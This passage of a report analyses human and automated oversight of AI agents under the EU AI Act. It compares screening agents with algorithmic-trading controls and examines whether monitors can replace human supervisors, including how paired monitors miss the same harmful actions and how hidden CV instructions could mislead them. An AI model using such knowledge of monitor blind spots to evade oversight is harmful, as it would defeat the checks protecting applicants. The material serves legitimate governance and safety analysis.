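Permission limits also conflict with how companies are using agents. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the share of tools that let agents act directly, for example by editing files or making payments, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. A firm that buys agents to save labour will keep finding reasons to give them more tools.

Limits are still the best place to start, because they take little effort to set up and do not depend on anyone's attention. If they eliminated a quarter of the recruitment firm's false alarms, full reviews would occupy 30 people instead of 40. Those people would spend more of their time on wrong rankings and unfair rejections, which no permission setting can prevent.

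## Algorithmic trading, where real-time monitoring is already law

Financial firms already have to monitor software in real time even though it acts faster than anyone can read. In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides at least one detail of an order to buy or sell, such as its price, size or timing. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets the organisational rules for investment firms that trade this way. These rules remain the basis of the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator.

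According to ESMA, these rules still apply if a trader authorises each order, because a program chose the order's details. Similarly, under the AI Act, a screening agent is still high-risk even if a person reviews its output.

### Who must monitor, and how quickly

Article 16 of the regulation requires a firm to monitor all its algorithmic trading for signs of disorderly trading, in real time, during the hours when it sends orders. The trader in charge of the algorithm must do this, and so must the risk management function or a separate risk control function. The risk staff must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge them. ESMA would not accept the head of the trading desk in the risk role, or an IT department, which it considers too weak to challenge a trader.

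Software must raise an alert within five seconds of the relevant event, but the people who receive it need only respond "in a timely manner". The firm must then take remedial action as soon as possible. A recital qualifies this last duty by referring to reasonable efficiency and expense.

The regulation therefore requires people to be on duty, but not to read every order. It also doesn't require real-time human supervision, since the market may have executed an order well before the alert appears. The alerts exist to "assist staff", so a firm could not replace its staff with the software.

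Unlike these rules, Article 26(2) of the AI Act does not require a deployer's overseers to be independent, so the recruitment firm could assign oversight to a manager whose bonus depends on filling vacancies quickly.

Stock exchanges and other trading venues provide another layer of monitoring. *Article 12 General monitoring obligations*, in the handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), requires venues to monitor members' orders in real time, individually and in total. The venues' alerts have the same five-second deadline. The recruitment firm's agents have no equivalent of an exchange, because no outside body receives every employer's rejections and can compare them.

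### Limits and the power to cancel

Five seconds is a long time for a trading program, so Article 15 also requires automatic limits that apply before an order reaches the market. Price collars block orders outside a set price range. Other limits cap an order's value and size, and the number of messages a firm can send. A throttle disables the system after a strategy has run a set number of times, and the system stays off until a designated employee switches it back on.

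ESMA treats hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, as compulsory and strongly recommends soft blocks, which warn the trader but can be dismissed. Article 15(6) lets a firm submit a blocked order only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. ESMA also expects risk and compliance staff to take part in any change to a hard limit.

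Article 12 requires a "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel some orders and leave the rest. Cancelling does not reverse completed trades, so if a faulty algorithm has already bought shares, the firm owns them and has to sell them at whatever price it can get.

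Checks for market manipulation have a slower timetable. A trader might create a false impression of demand by placing orders they intend to cancel, and each order could look normal. Article 13 requires an automated surveillance system that covers every order and can replay past trading. Its alerts must be ready at the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if the process includes manual work. Staff then investigate the alerts and compare them with the firm's other trading. The firm must review the system at least once a year, including how well it limits false alarms and missed cases.

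A firm may buy the software from a vendor, but Article 4 leaves it fully responsible for complying with the regulation. A firm may also delegate analyzing data and generating alerts under a recital in the EU's market-abuse rules, reproduced by EU Monitor, but it remains responsible. ESMA expects a firm that outsources its trading algorithms to be able to suspend them without the vendor's consent. The recruitment firm should want the same right in its contract for screening agents.

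### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares, lost over $460 million after its software malfunctioned for 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what went wrong. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

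Knight's order router received customers' orders, known as parent orders, and split them into smaller child orders for the exchanges. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still had a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting the function.

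The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When customers' orders with that setting reached the eighth server on 1 August, they activated Power Peg. It kept sending child orders because it could no longer detect that the parent orders were complete.

The router turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or almost 19,000 trades per order and about 1,500 a second. The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a cap on the size of single orders would probably not have stopped them. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, meaning it sold shares it did not own.

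The first warnings were 97 automated emails, which Knight's system began sending to a group of employees at about 8:01, well before the market opened at 9:30. The emails named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them to diagnose the fault afterwards.

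Senior staff were also watching live, and when the market opened they noticed large positions building up in one of Knight's accounts. But their monitoring tool relied entirely on people, raised no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. If the positions had grown evenly over the 45 minutes, they would have passed that limit within the first second, and an alert five seconds after the start would have come after roughly 7,400 trades.

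Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technology team tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which caused new orders to activate Power Peg on those servers too.

The SEC identified several missing controls:

- a second technician's check of the installation;
- a process for treating the warning emails as part of system monitoring;
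- a comparison between orders entering and leaving the router;
- a firm-wide financial limit that automatically blocked further orders;
- clear guidance on when staff should disconnect a faulty system.

None of these required better artificial intelligence. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups. In October 2011, it had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data to generate real quotes. Knight then changed that system and a checklist, but did not broadly consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

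A market access rule already required Knight to have controls on erroneous orders. SEC (2013) reports that Knight paid $12 million to settle charges under the rule, which the SEC had never enforced before.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Citigroup did have automatic blocks, but they stopped only part of a mistaken order on 2 May 2022. A trader typed a figure into the wrong field and created a basket of shares worth $444 billion instead of $58 million. According to Better Regulation, Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion, and the remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

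The trader had received a pop-up with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. According to the Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings at once without noticing the mistake. The FCA (2024) found that two of the hard blocks together stopped $248 billion. It also criticised Citigroup for having no hard block that would have rejected the whole basket, and for real-time monitoring that escalated alerts too slowly.

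Like the testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, the trader was asked to decide and approved the order. The hard blocks worked because they didn't leave the decision to the trader. But regulators publish cases like Knight and Citigroup because something went wrong, so these two cases can't show how often trading controls succeed.

### AI in trading and the AI Act

ESMA confirms that algorithmic trading is not a high-risk use under the AI Act, even if the program contains an AI model. The monitoring duty in Article 26(5) will therefore not apply to trading software in December 2027, when it begins for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. ESMA notes, however, that the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year.

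In the European Commission's online text, the clause that lets financial institutions meet this duty through their own governance rules is in the article on deployers of high-risk systems, so it concerns uses such as credit scoring. The clause doesn't make trading software high-risk or extend the five-second rule to credit scoring.

Neither the EU's main law on investment services nor the 2017 regulation specifically mentions AI. In its briefing, ESMA tries to fit AI into the existing duties. It reports that some firms use AI, including generative AI, to produce the signals that conventional trading algorithms act on, often with no human intervention. Firms should consider the risks of such signals when setting pre-trade limits, and should cover AI in their annual self-assessment. They must also be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

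ESMA warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested, and suggests that firms consider retesting after they retrain a model. A vendor that adjusts a screening agent's instructions every week faces a similar problem. Each adjustment might seem too small to test, but after six months the agent could be rejecting different people.

### How far the comparison holds for AI agents

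Trading limits work without any understanding of the program that placed an order. A price collar can block an order priced 20% away from the market, whether the cause is a typing error or an AI model's odd prediction. The same approach suits agents that spend money. In Anthropic's vending-machine trial, a minimum price tied to cost would have stopped the agent from selling metal cubes at a loss.

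A cap is much less useful when the harm depends on what a message means. Each of the recruitment firm's copies normally rejects about 48 applicants an hour. A cap of 100 an hour would quickly stop a copy that got stuck in a loop and rejected everyone, which is the kind of fault Knight had. But a copy that misread every Brazilian diploma could keep rejecting about 48 people an hour without ever reaching the cap.

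| Trading control | Counterpart for screening agents | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on messages | Cap on rejections per copy per hour | An unfair rejection at the normal rate |
| Running total of child orders | One final decision per applicant | A single decision that is wrong |
| Cancelling unexecuted orders | Clearing the outbox of unsent rejections | Low rankings that recruiters have already used |
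| Next-day surveillance for market abuse | Overnight comparison of rejection rates between groups | Unfair treatment of one person |

Trading firms also have better evidence that something is wrong. They can compare their own logs with the exchange's, as the regulation requires, and calculate their exposure in real time. A bad position soon shows up as a loss. The recruitment firm can tell from its mail server that a rejection went out, but not whether the applicant was qualified.

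The losses also fall on different people. Knight's errors moved share prices, which hurt some other traders and helped others, but Knight lost $460 million. It had a strong financial reason to want better controls and still lacked them. A recruitment firm loses little when its agents reject a good applicant, particularly if another good applicant gets the job, so it has less financial reason to pay for monitoring.

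The closest parallel to unfair screening is probably market manipulation, because both can consist of many actions that look acceptable one by one. EU law allows alerts about possible manipulation to come on the next trading day, followed by a human investigation. The recruitment firm could follow the same timetable if it held its rejections in the outbox overnight. Delay matters more in recruitment because an applicant needs the correction while the job is open, whereas an authority can still punish a manipulator months later.

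## Whether automated monitoring can replace the human supervisor

In the scheme for the recruitment firm's 200 screening agents, software checks every action, but people still decide the flagged cases and release the rejections. A deployer might want to go further and leave all of this to an automated monitor. The argument for doing so has four premises:

- Monitoring and human oversight exist to prevent harm.
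- People cannot act in time to prevent it.
- Software can.
- The law fixes the aims and leaves the means to the deployer.

If these hold, software may replace the human supervisor. The argument matters for uses such as recruitment, where the AI Act's duty to assign human oversight begins in December 2027. Most deployers of coding agents don't need it, because that duty will usually not apply to them.

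### Whether oversight exists only to prevent harm

Under Article 14(2), quoted in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), the aim of human oversight is to prevent or reduce harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Sterz and colleagues' *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) also treats reducing risk as the main objective. On this view, an automated monitor does the job better than a person if it prevents more harm.

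But people in automated systems have other roles too. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists correcting errors and keeping a system resilient, but also justifying decisions, protecting the dignity of those affected and being accountable. Even if a monitor blocked every unfair rejection, an applicant who was fairly rejected might want a person to explain the decision and listen to her response.

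Defenders of replacement can reply that none of this requires a supervisor, since a complaints officer could explain the rejection a week later without having watched an agent. The Act also deals with explanations separately. As Gardhouse and colleagues note, deployers must explain a high-risk system's role in decisions that significantly affect people. This is a good reply, but it removes only the need for someone to watch the agents, and the firm still needs someone to explain the decisions.

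### Whether people are too slow and software is good enough

A firm can give people time to stop a rejection by holding it overnight instead of sending it immediately. Defenders of automated monitoring can answer that extra time doesn't make people good at checking machines. The EDPS quotes Bainbridge's 1983 argument that a company automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check the machine. She called this "an impossible task".

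Bainbridge's argument is strongest where the machine is better than the operator. It is weaker for a recruitment firm that buys agents because they are cheap, since an experienced recruiter may still be a better judge of a Brazilian engineering diploma. Bainbridge also left the operator the task of judging, at a more general level, whether the computer's decisions were acceptable. For the firm, that could mean studying rejection rates and samples instead of following each action.

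Software is fast enough to monitor these agents. Whether it is accurate enough depends on what it is compared with, and defenders of automated monitoring can fairly insist on real reviewers instead of perfect ones. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check stopped far more dangerous coding commands than the testers did, but that is weak evidence about unfair rejections.

### How much the deployer may choose

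Article 26(2) of the Act, in the European Commission's online text, requires deployers to assign oversight to natural persons. The Act otherwise leaves deployers some choice in how they monitor and organise their resources.

The Act would have to be amended before a deployer could assign the role to software, even if software would serve the Act's purpose by protecting applicants better. Courts use a law's purpose to interpret unclear wording, but "natural persons" is clear.

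The Act sets no minimum number of overseers for uses such as recruitment, so the firm could name one person, give her a stop button and leave everything else to the monitor. That might satisfy the letter of the requirement to assign an overseer, but she must also have the necessary competence, authority and support. Whether the arrangement is lawful therefore depends on which functions she has to keep and whether she can perform them.

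### Six functions of a supervisor

| Function | Can software do it? | Does EU law allow it? | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a problem | Yes, with errors | Yes, as part of the deployer's monitoring | How much monitoring the overseers must still do themselves |
| Interpret it | Partly | Yes, as an aid to people | Whether an overseer may rely on a model's summary |
| Interrupt the agents | Yes, faster than people | Yes, if a person can also stop them | Whether a person must be able to stop each harmful action in time |
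| Decide whether to suspend use | It can apply a rule set in advance | Probably, if the rule triggers suspension | Whether software may decide that use can continue |
| Notify the provider and authorities | It can draft and send a notice | Probably, on the deployer's behalf | Whether software may decide that an event need not be reported |
| Answer for the outcome | No | No | How responsibility is divided between the deployer, the vendor and the model's developer |

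Detection is the easiest function to hand over to software. *Human oversight of AI systems*, published on the Polish legal website In Principle, gives the example of a system that decides on salary increases. The overseers would check that the system as a whole stayed within a defined level of parity, rather than examine individual decisions. Software could calculate the level of parity, and people would decide what level was acceptable.

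Interpretation is harder to automate because a convincing summary can mislead its reader. The EDPS describes a 2021 study in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments, some with recommendations from a machine-learning system. When the system's recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians' choices were significantly less accurate. A monitor's easily understood explanation of a rejection could have the same effect on a recruiter.

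*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on liability and human oversight, summarizes Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, but not that a person be present. An automatic pause is compatible with that requirement, but a monitor that could restart the agents against the overseer's decision would not be.

The decision to suspend use is different because one possible error is much more serious than the other. If software wrongly stops the recruitment firm's agents, applicants wait a little longer, but if it wrongly lets the agents continue, the firm could reject thousands more people and breach Article 26(5). That paragraph does not expressly require a natural person to make the decision, so a company can probably let software suspend use automatically. Letting software dismiss a suspected risk without human review would be much less safe.

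Notification similarly requires someone to decide which events meet the legal test, or at least to set the criteria and check them. A system that reported every alarm would send the authorities 1,938 notices a day from this one firm, nearly all of them false. Article 26(12) also requires deployers to cooperate with authorities afterwards. Software can retrieve the logs an inspector asks for, but the inspector will probably also want to ask someone why the firm kept its agents running.

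### Monitors that fail together

Kolt, a legal scholar who also co-wrote *Regulating AI Agents*, considers the use of AI agents to monitor other AI agents promising but potentially perilous, because monitoring agents "are susceptible to the same risks as other AI agents" (*Governing AI Agents*, 2025). A monitor's failure could also do wider damage if companies come to trust agents more because they are monitored.

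Suppose the recruitment firm uses two monitors, each with 95% recall, and holds an action if either one flags it. The share of harmful actions that both miss is

combined miss rate = first monitor's miss rate × share of its misses that the second also misses.

If the monitors fail independently, the second misses 5% of what the first missed, and the combined miss rate is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. With about 19 harmful actions a day, both would miss one roughly every 21 working days. If the monitors always fail on the same actions, the combined rate stays at 5%, or about one missed action a day. If the second misses half of what the first missed, the combined rate is 2.5%, ten times the rate for independent monitors.

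Both monitors are likely to miss the same harmful actions if they use the same underlying model or receive the same incomplete data. If neither receives the record of the failed diploma search, neither can detect that the agent treated an unknown diploma as a missing one. Hidden instructions in a CV could also mislead both. A firm can reduce this overlap by using models from different developers, or by combining an AI model with fixed rules and statistics. It can measure the remaining overlap by planting 1,000 harmful actions. The first monitor should miss about 50, and the firm can count how many of those the second one catches.

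A second monitor also adds false alarms. If each monitor flags 1% of harmless actions and their errors are independent, the firm gets about 3,820 false alarms a day instead of 1,920. Reviewing each one for a full ten minutes would then take about 80 people instead of 40.

People don't fail independently of software either. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 13.6% of all dangerous commands, but only about 5% of those the automated check missed (six of 116). If the failures had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of them. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise. So adding a human reviewer may help less than people's overall success rate suggests.

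Kolt also draws on the economics of delegation. An employer can motivate a human agent with pay and penalties, but these do not work on an AI agent, which has no interest in money and often fails because it lacks competence. The same is true of an automated monitor, which a firm can retrain or replace but cannot deter. Defenders of automated monitoring can reply that retraining a monitor corrects it everywhere at once, while each human reviewer has to learn separately. This is an advantage, but only for faults the firm has found.

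Kolt also argues that monitoring identifies problems but "does not penalize or prevent them". This is true of a monitor that only raises alarms, as OpenAI's response to its June alarm showed, but a monitor that holds an email before the mail server sends it does prevent harm.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on the lessons of technological disasters, lists safety "delegated to guard models" as a modern form of the old mistake of believing that safe components make a safe system. The recruitment firm's monitor might correctly flag a rejection email and its outbox correctly release emails at eight in the morning, but if nobody had connected the two, the flagged email would still go out. Testing the monitor alone would not reveal this fault.

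Kolt also considers human monitoring inadequate on its own, because it is impractical at the speed and scale at which agents operate and undermines the reason for using them, so he doesn't conclude that companies should go back to it.

### Alarms that need a value judgement

An automated monitor can check whether an email has the right recipient because that question has a correct answer, but it is less obvious what would count as a correct answer when the question is whether a rejection was discriminatory.

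A job advertisement might ask for recent experience, and an agent might reject a woman who spent three years caring for her father. The agent has applied the requirement accurately, but the requirement may exclude more women than men. Under EU law, a neutral rule with that effect can be indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify it as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Software can calculate how many women and men the rule excludes, but whether recent experience is necessary depends on what the job involves, how quickly a new employee could catch up, and how much inconvenience the employer should accept to avoid excluding carers.

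An AI model could argue competently for either answer, and defenders of automated monitoring may say that it would judge more consistently than tired reviewers. The Joint Research Centre's experiments with professionals also showed that involving a person does not guarantee a fair decision.

If the standard is wrong, though, a consistent monitor will approve the same unfair rejection thousands of times. Someone in the firm has to choose the standard, defend it to applicants and authorities, and change it if the defence fails. Once the firm has concluded that three years of caring don't disqualify anyone from a particular job, software can apply that conclusion to every applicant, so a person doesn't have to decide each case. People would still need to decide cases the standard doesn't cover, and to review the standard from time to time.

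### What a log can prove

A firm that relied on monitoring software might hope to use the monitor's records to show its compliance. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, examines what such a record must contain to establish a legally relevant fact. For yes-or-no questions about particular events, the record must assign events to the relevant legal categories and capture the relation on which the answer depends, such as who had authority at the time or which data a message came from.

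For example, an inspector might ask whether anyone could have stopped the rejection of the engineer with the Brazilian diploma. A basic log might show only when the agent sent the email and that it had permission to, which doesn't answer the question even if the log is complete and nobody has tampered with it. An outbox could also record who had the authority to block the email and how long that person had between the agent drafting it and sending it, which the inspector needs to know.

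Even a record that meets these conditions doesn't prove that oversight was effective. It may be incomplete or wrong, and an overseer with 16 hours to block an email may never have opened it. According to Janssen, a well-structured record can count as evidence towards the duties in Articles 14 and 26 but does not discharge them. The same applies to an alarm, which can show that the firm's software detected a risk but may also show that the firm did nothing about it.

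The criterion doesn't cover fairness, which Janssen excludes because fairness concerns a pattern of behaviour rather than a particular event. The criterion is also untested. Janssen plans to give three groups of experts the same cases with different kinds of records, but has published no results.

How useful a log is will depend on how authorities test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A firm with good logs and one named overseer might pass a checklist, but it would probably fail if an authority planted 50 unfair rejections and counted how many the overseer stopped.

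### When the overseer only absorbs the blame

The opposite danger is that a firm keeps a human supervisor who can't supervise anything. Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone", in which human operators take the blame for accidents they did not fully control. MIT Technology Review explains that, unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by shifting blame to the nearest operator. The article also calls such a person a "liability sponge", which is Fink's term too.

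An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The EDPS reports that US investigators criticised her for being distracted, but also found that Uber's system did not adequately ensure that she was supervising the car. According to the Harvard JOLT Digest, Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, and the driver was charged with negligent homicide. The driver could have watched the road, but if the recruitment firm made one person approve all 76,800 daily rejections, that person would have less than four tenths of a second for each.

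Overseers can also face blame whatever they do. The Harvard JOLT Digest describes social workers who use predictive software in child welfare. If they override the software and a tragedy follows, people blame them for ignoring the data, and if they follow it and it discriminates, people blame them for enforcing its bias. A recruiter might similarly face criticism for interviewing too many or too few of the candidates the agent had ranked low.

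Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises Fink's view that civil servants may be formally accountable for decisions they lack the time or understanding to influence, which sets them up for failure. Fink argues that human oversight works best when an organisation defines its goals in advance and gives people tasks they can do well. People are poor at checking whether a system's output is accurate, but they can listen to those affected. Her examples come from public authorities, but the mismatch between accountability and influence would be the same in a company.

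Using a reviewer as a liability sponge also harms the people oversight is supposed to protect, because a firm that can dismiss one reviewer after a scandal has less reason to fix its agents. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices to welfare recipients. The EDPS reports that performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy and that many employees processed the notices without proper review. Blaming the employees would not have changed those targets.

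The best argument for replacement may be that a firm without a nominal overseer can't blame her for its failures, and nobody would mistake its automated decisions for human ones. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that arrangements with a human in the loop often fail for reasons outside that person's control, and recommends that the law avoid unproductive scapegoating. But the firm could then blame the monitor's vendor, who could blame the developer of the underlying model, so removing the overseer would spare her unfair blame without making anyone else answerable to the applicant.

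The AI Act already places the duties in Article 26 on the deployer, so the firm, not its reviewer, would normally pay any fine for breaching them. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) supports holding the deployer responsible, because organisations decide whether to deploy a system, how much authority to give it and which risks to accept. But it points out that liability may only punish a deployer after a failure, and many failures begin with a shortcut that seemed reasonable at the time. Liability for systems that can act therefore has to lead to preventive controls and usable evidence.

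*How to Count AIs* (2026) objects that holding a person liable deters nothing if preventing the harm was impracticable. Blaming a reviewer who has four tenths of a second per case is therefore pointless. But the case for holding the firm liable stands, because the firm could usually have prevented the harm by running fewer agents, holding the emails or hiring more staff.

Rejected applicants may still find it hard to get compensation. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made claims involving AI easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it from its work programme in February 2025. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that a revised Product Liability Directive remains, which member states must adopt into national law by 9 December 2026. It helps claimants by imposing duties to disclose evidence and by providing presumptions of defect and causation. But the directive mainly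 covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone who lost a job opportunity would usually have to rely on discrimination or data protection law.

### Full replacement, partial replacement or no deployment

Many deployers of coding agents can fully replace the human supervisor with automated monitoring, which can be reasonable when they can test and reverse the agents' work. For high-risk systems, full replacement conflicts with Article 26(2), however good the monitor is. Lawmakers could change that rule, but they would need much better evidence than exists now, including independent tests on the kinds of harm that matter in each use. They would also have to decide who explains decisions and hears complaints.

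Under the second position, software takes over watching the agents. It checks all activity and may stop it, but people still set the standards, decide difficult cases, restart the agents and answer to applicants and authorities. This position fits the Act best, because the monitoring duty leaves deployers some freedom in how they monitor, while the oversight duty requires natural persons.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the people in charge learn most of what they know from the software. An overseer with full authority to stop the agents won't use it if the monitor misses the problem, so she also needs random samples and complaints from applicants. Overseers can also get into the habit of deferring to the software. When police in Durham, England, began using a tool that scored suspects' risk of reoffending, officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool's recommendation,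 according to the EDPS. The EDPS advises deployers to treat a system as autonomous whenever people rely heavily on its recommendations. A firm that ignored this advice could in practice replace its human supervisor with software, leaving her nominally in charge and liable for its failures.

The third position is that organisations shouldn't deploy agents where people can't supervise them. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable changes in behaviour cannot currently comply with the Act, which supports this position for those agents. The EDPS's warning against using human oversight as a safety net to justify deploying a defective system also supports it.

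Critics can answer that human recruiters also make mistakes. If the recruitment firm switched off its agents, people might reject the same applicants for worse reasons and leave fewer records. That is a fair point, but the firm would need to show that its agents did better, which it can't do without effective monitoring.

If "supervise" means that a person must follow every action, this position would rule out most uses of parallel agents. If it means that someone can understand what the agents are doing and step in before harm becomes irreversible, this position is close to the second one, with the added condition that the firm must stop when it can't meet that standard.

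The firm can apply that condition to one kind of action instead of the whole agent. If the firm has no outbox and nobody can stop a rejection in time, the agents could still rank applicants while recruiters decide on and send the rejections. Someone would then need to be able to correct the rankings before the recruiters relied on them.
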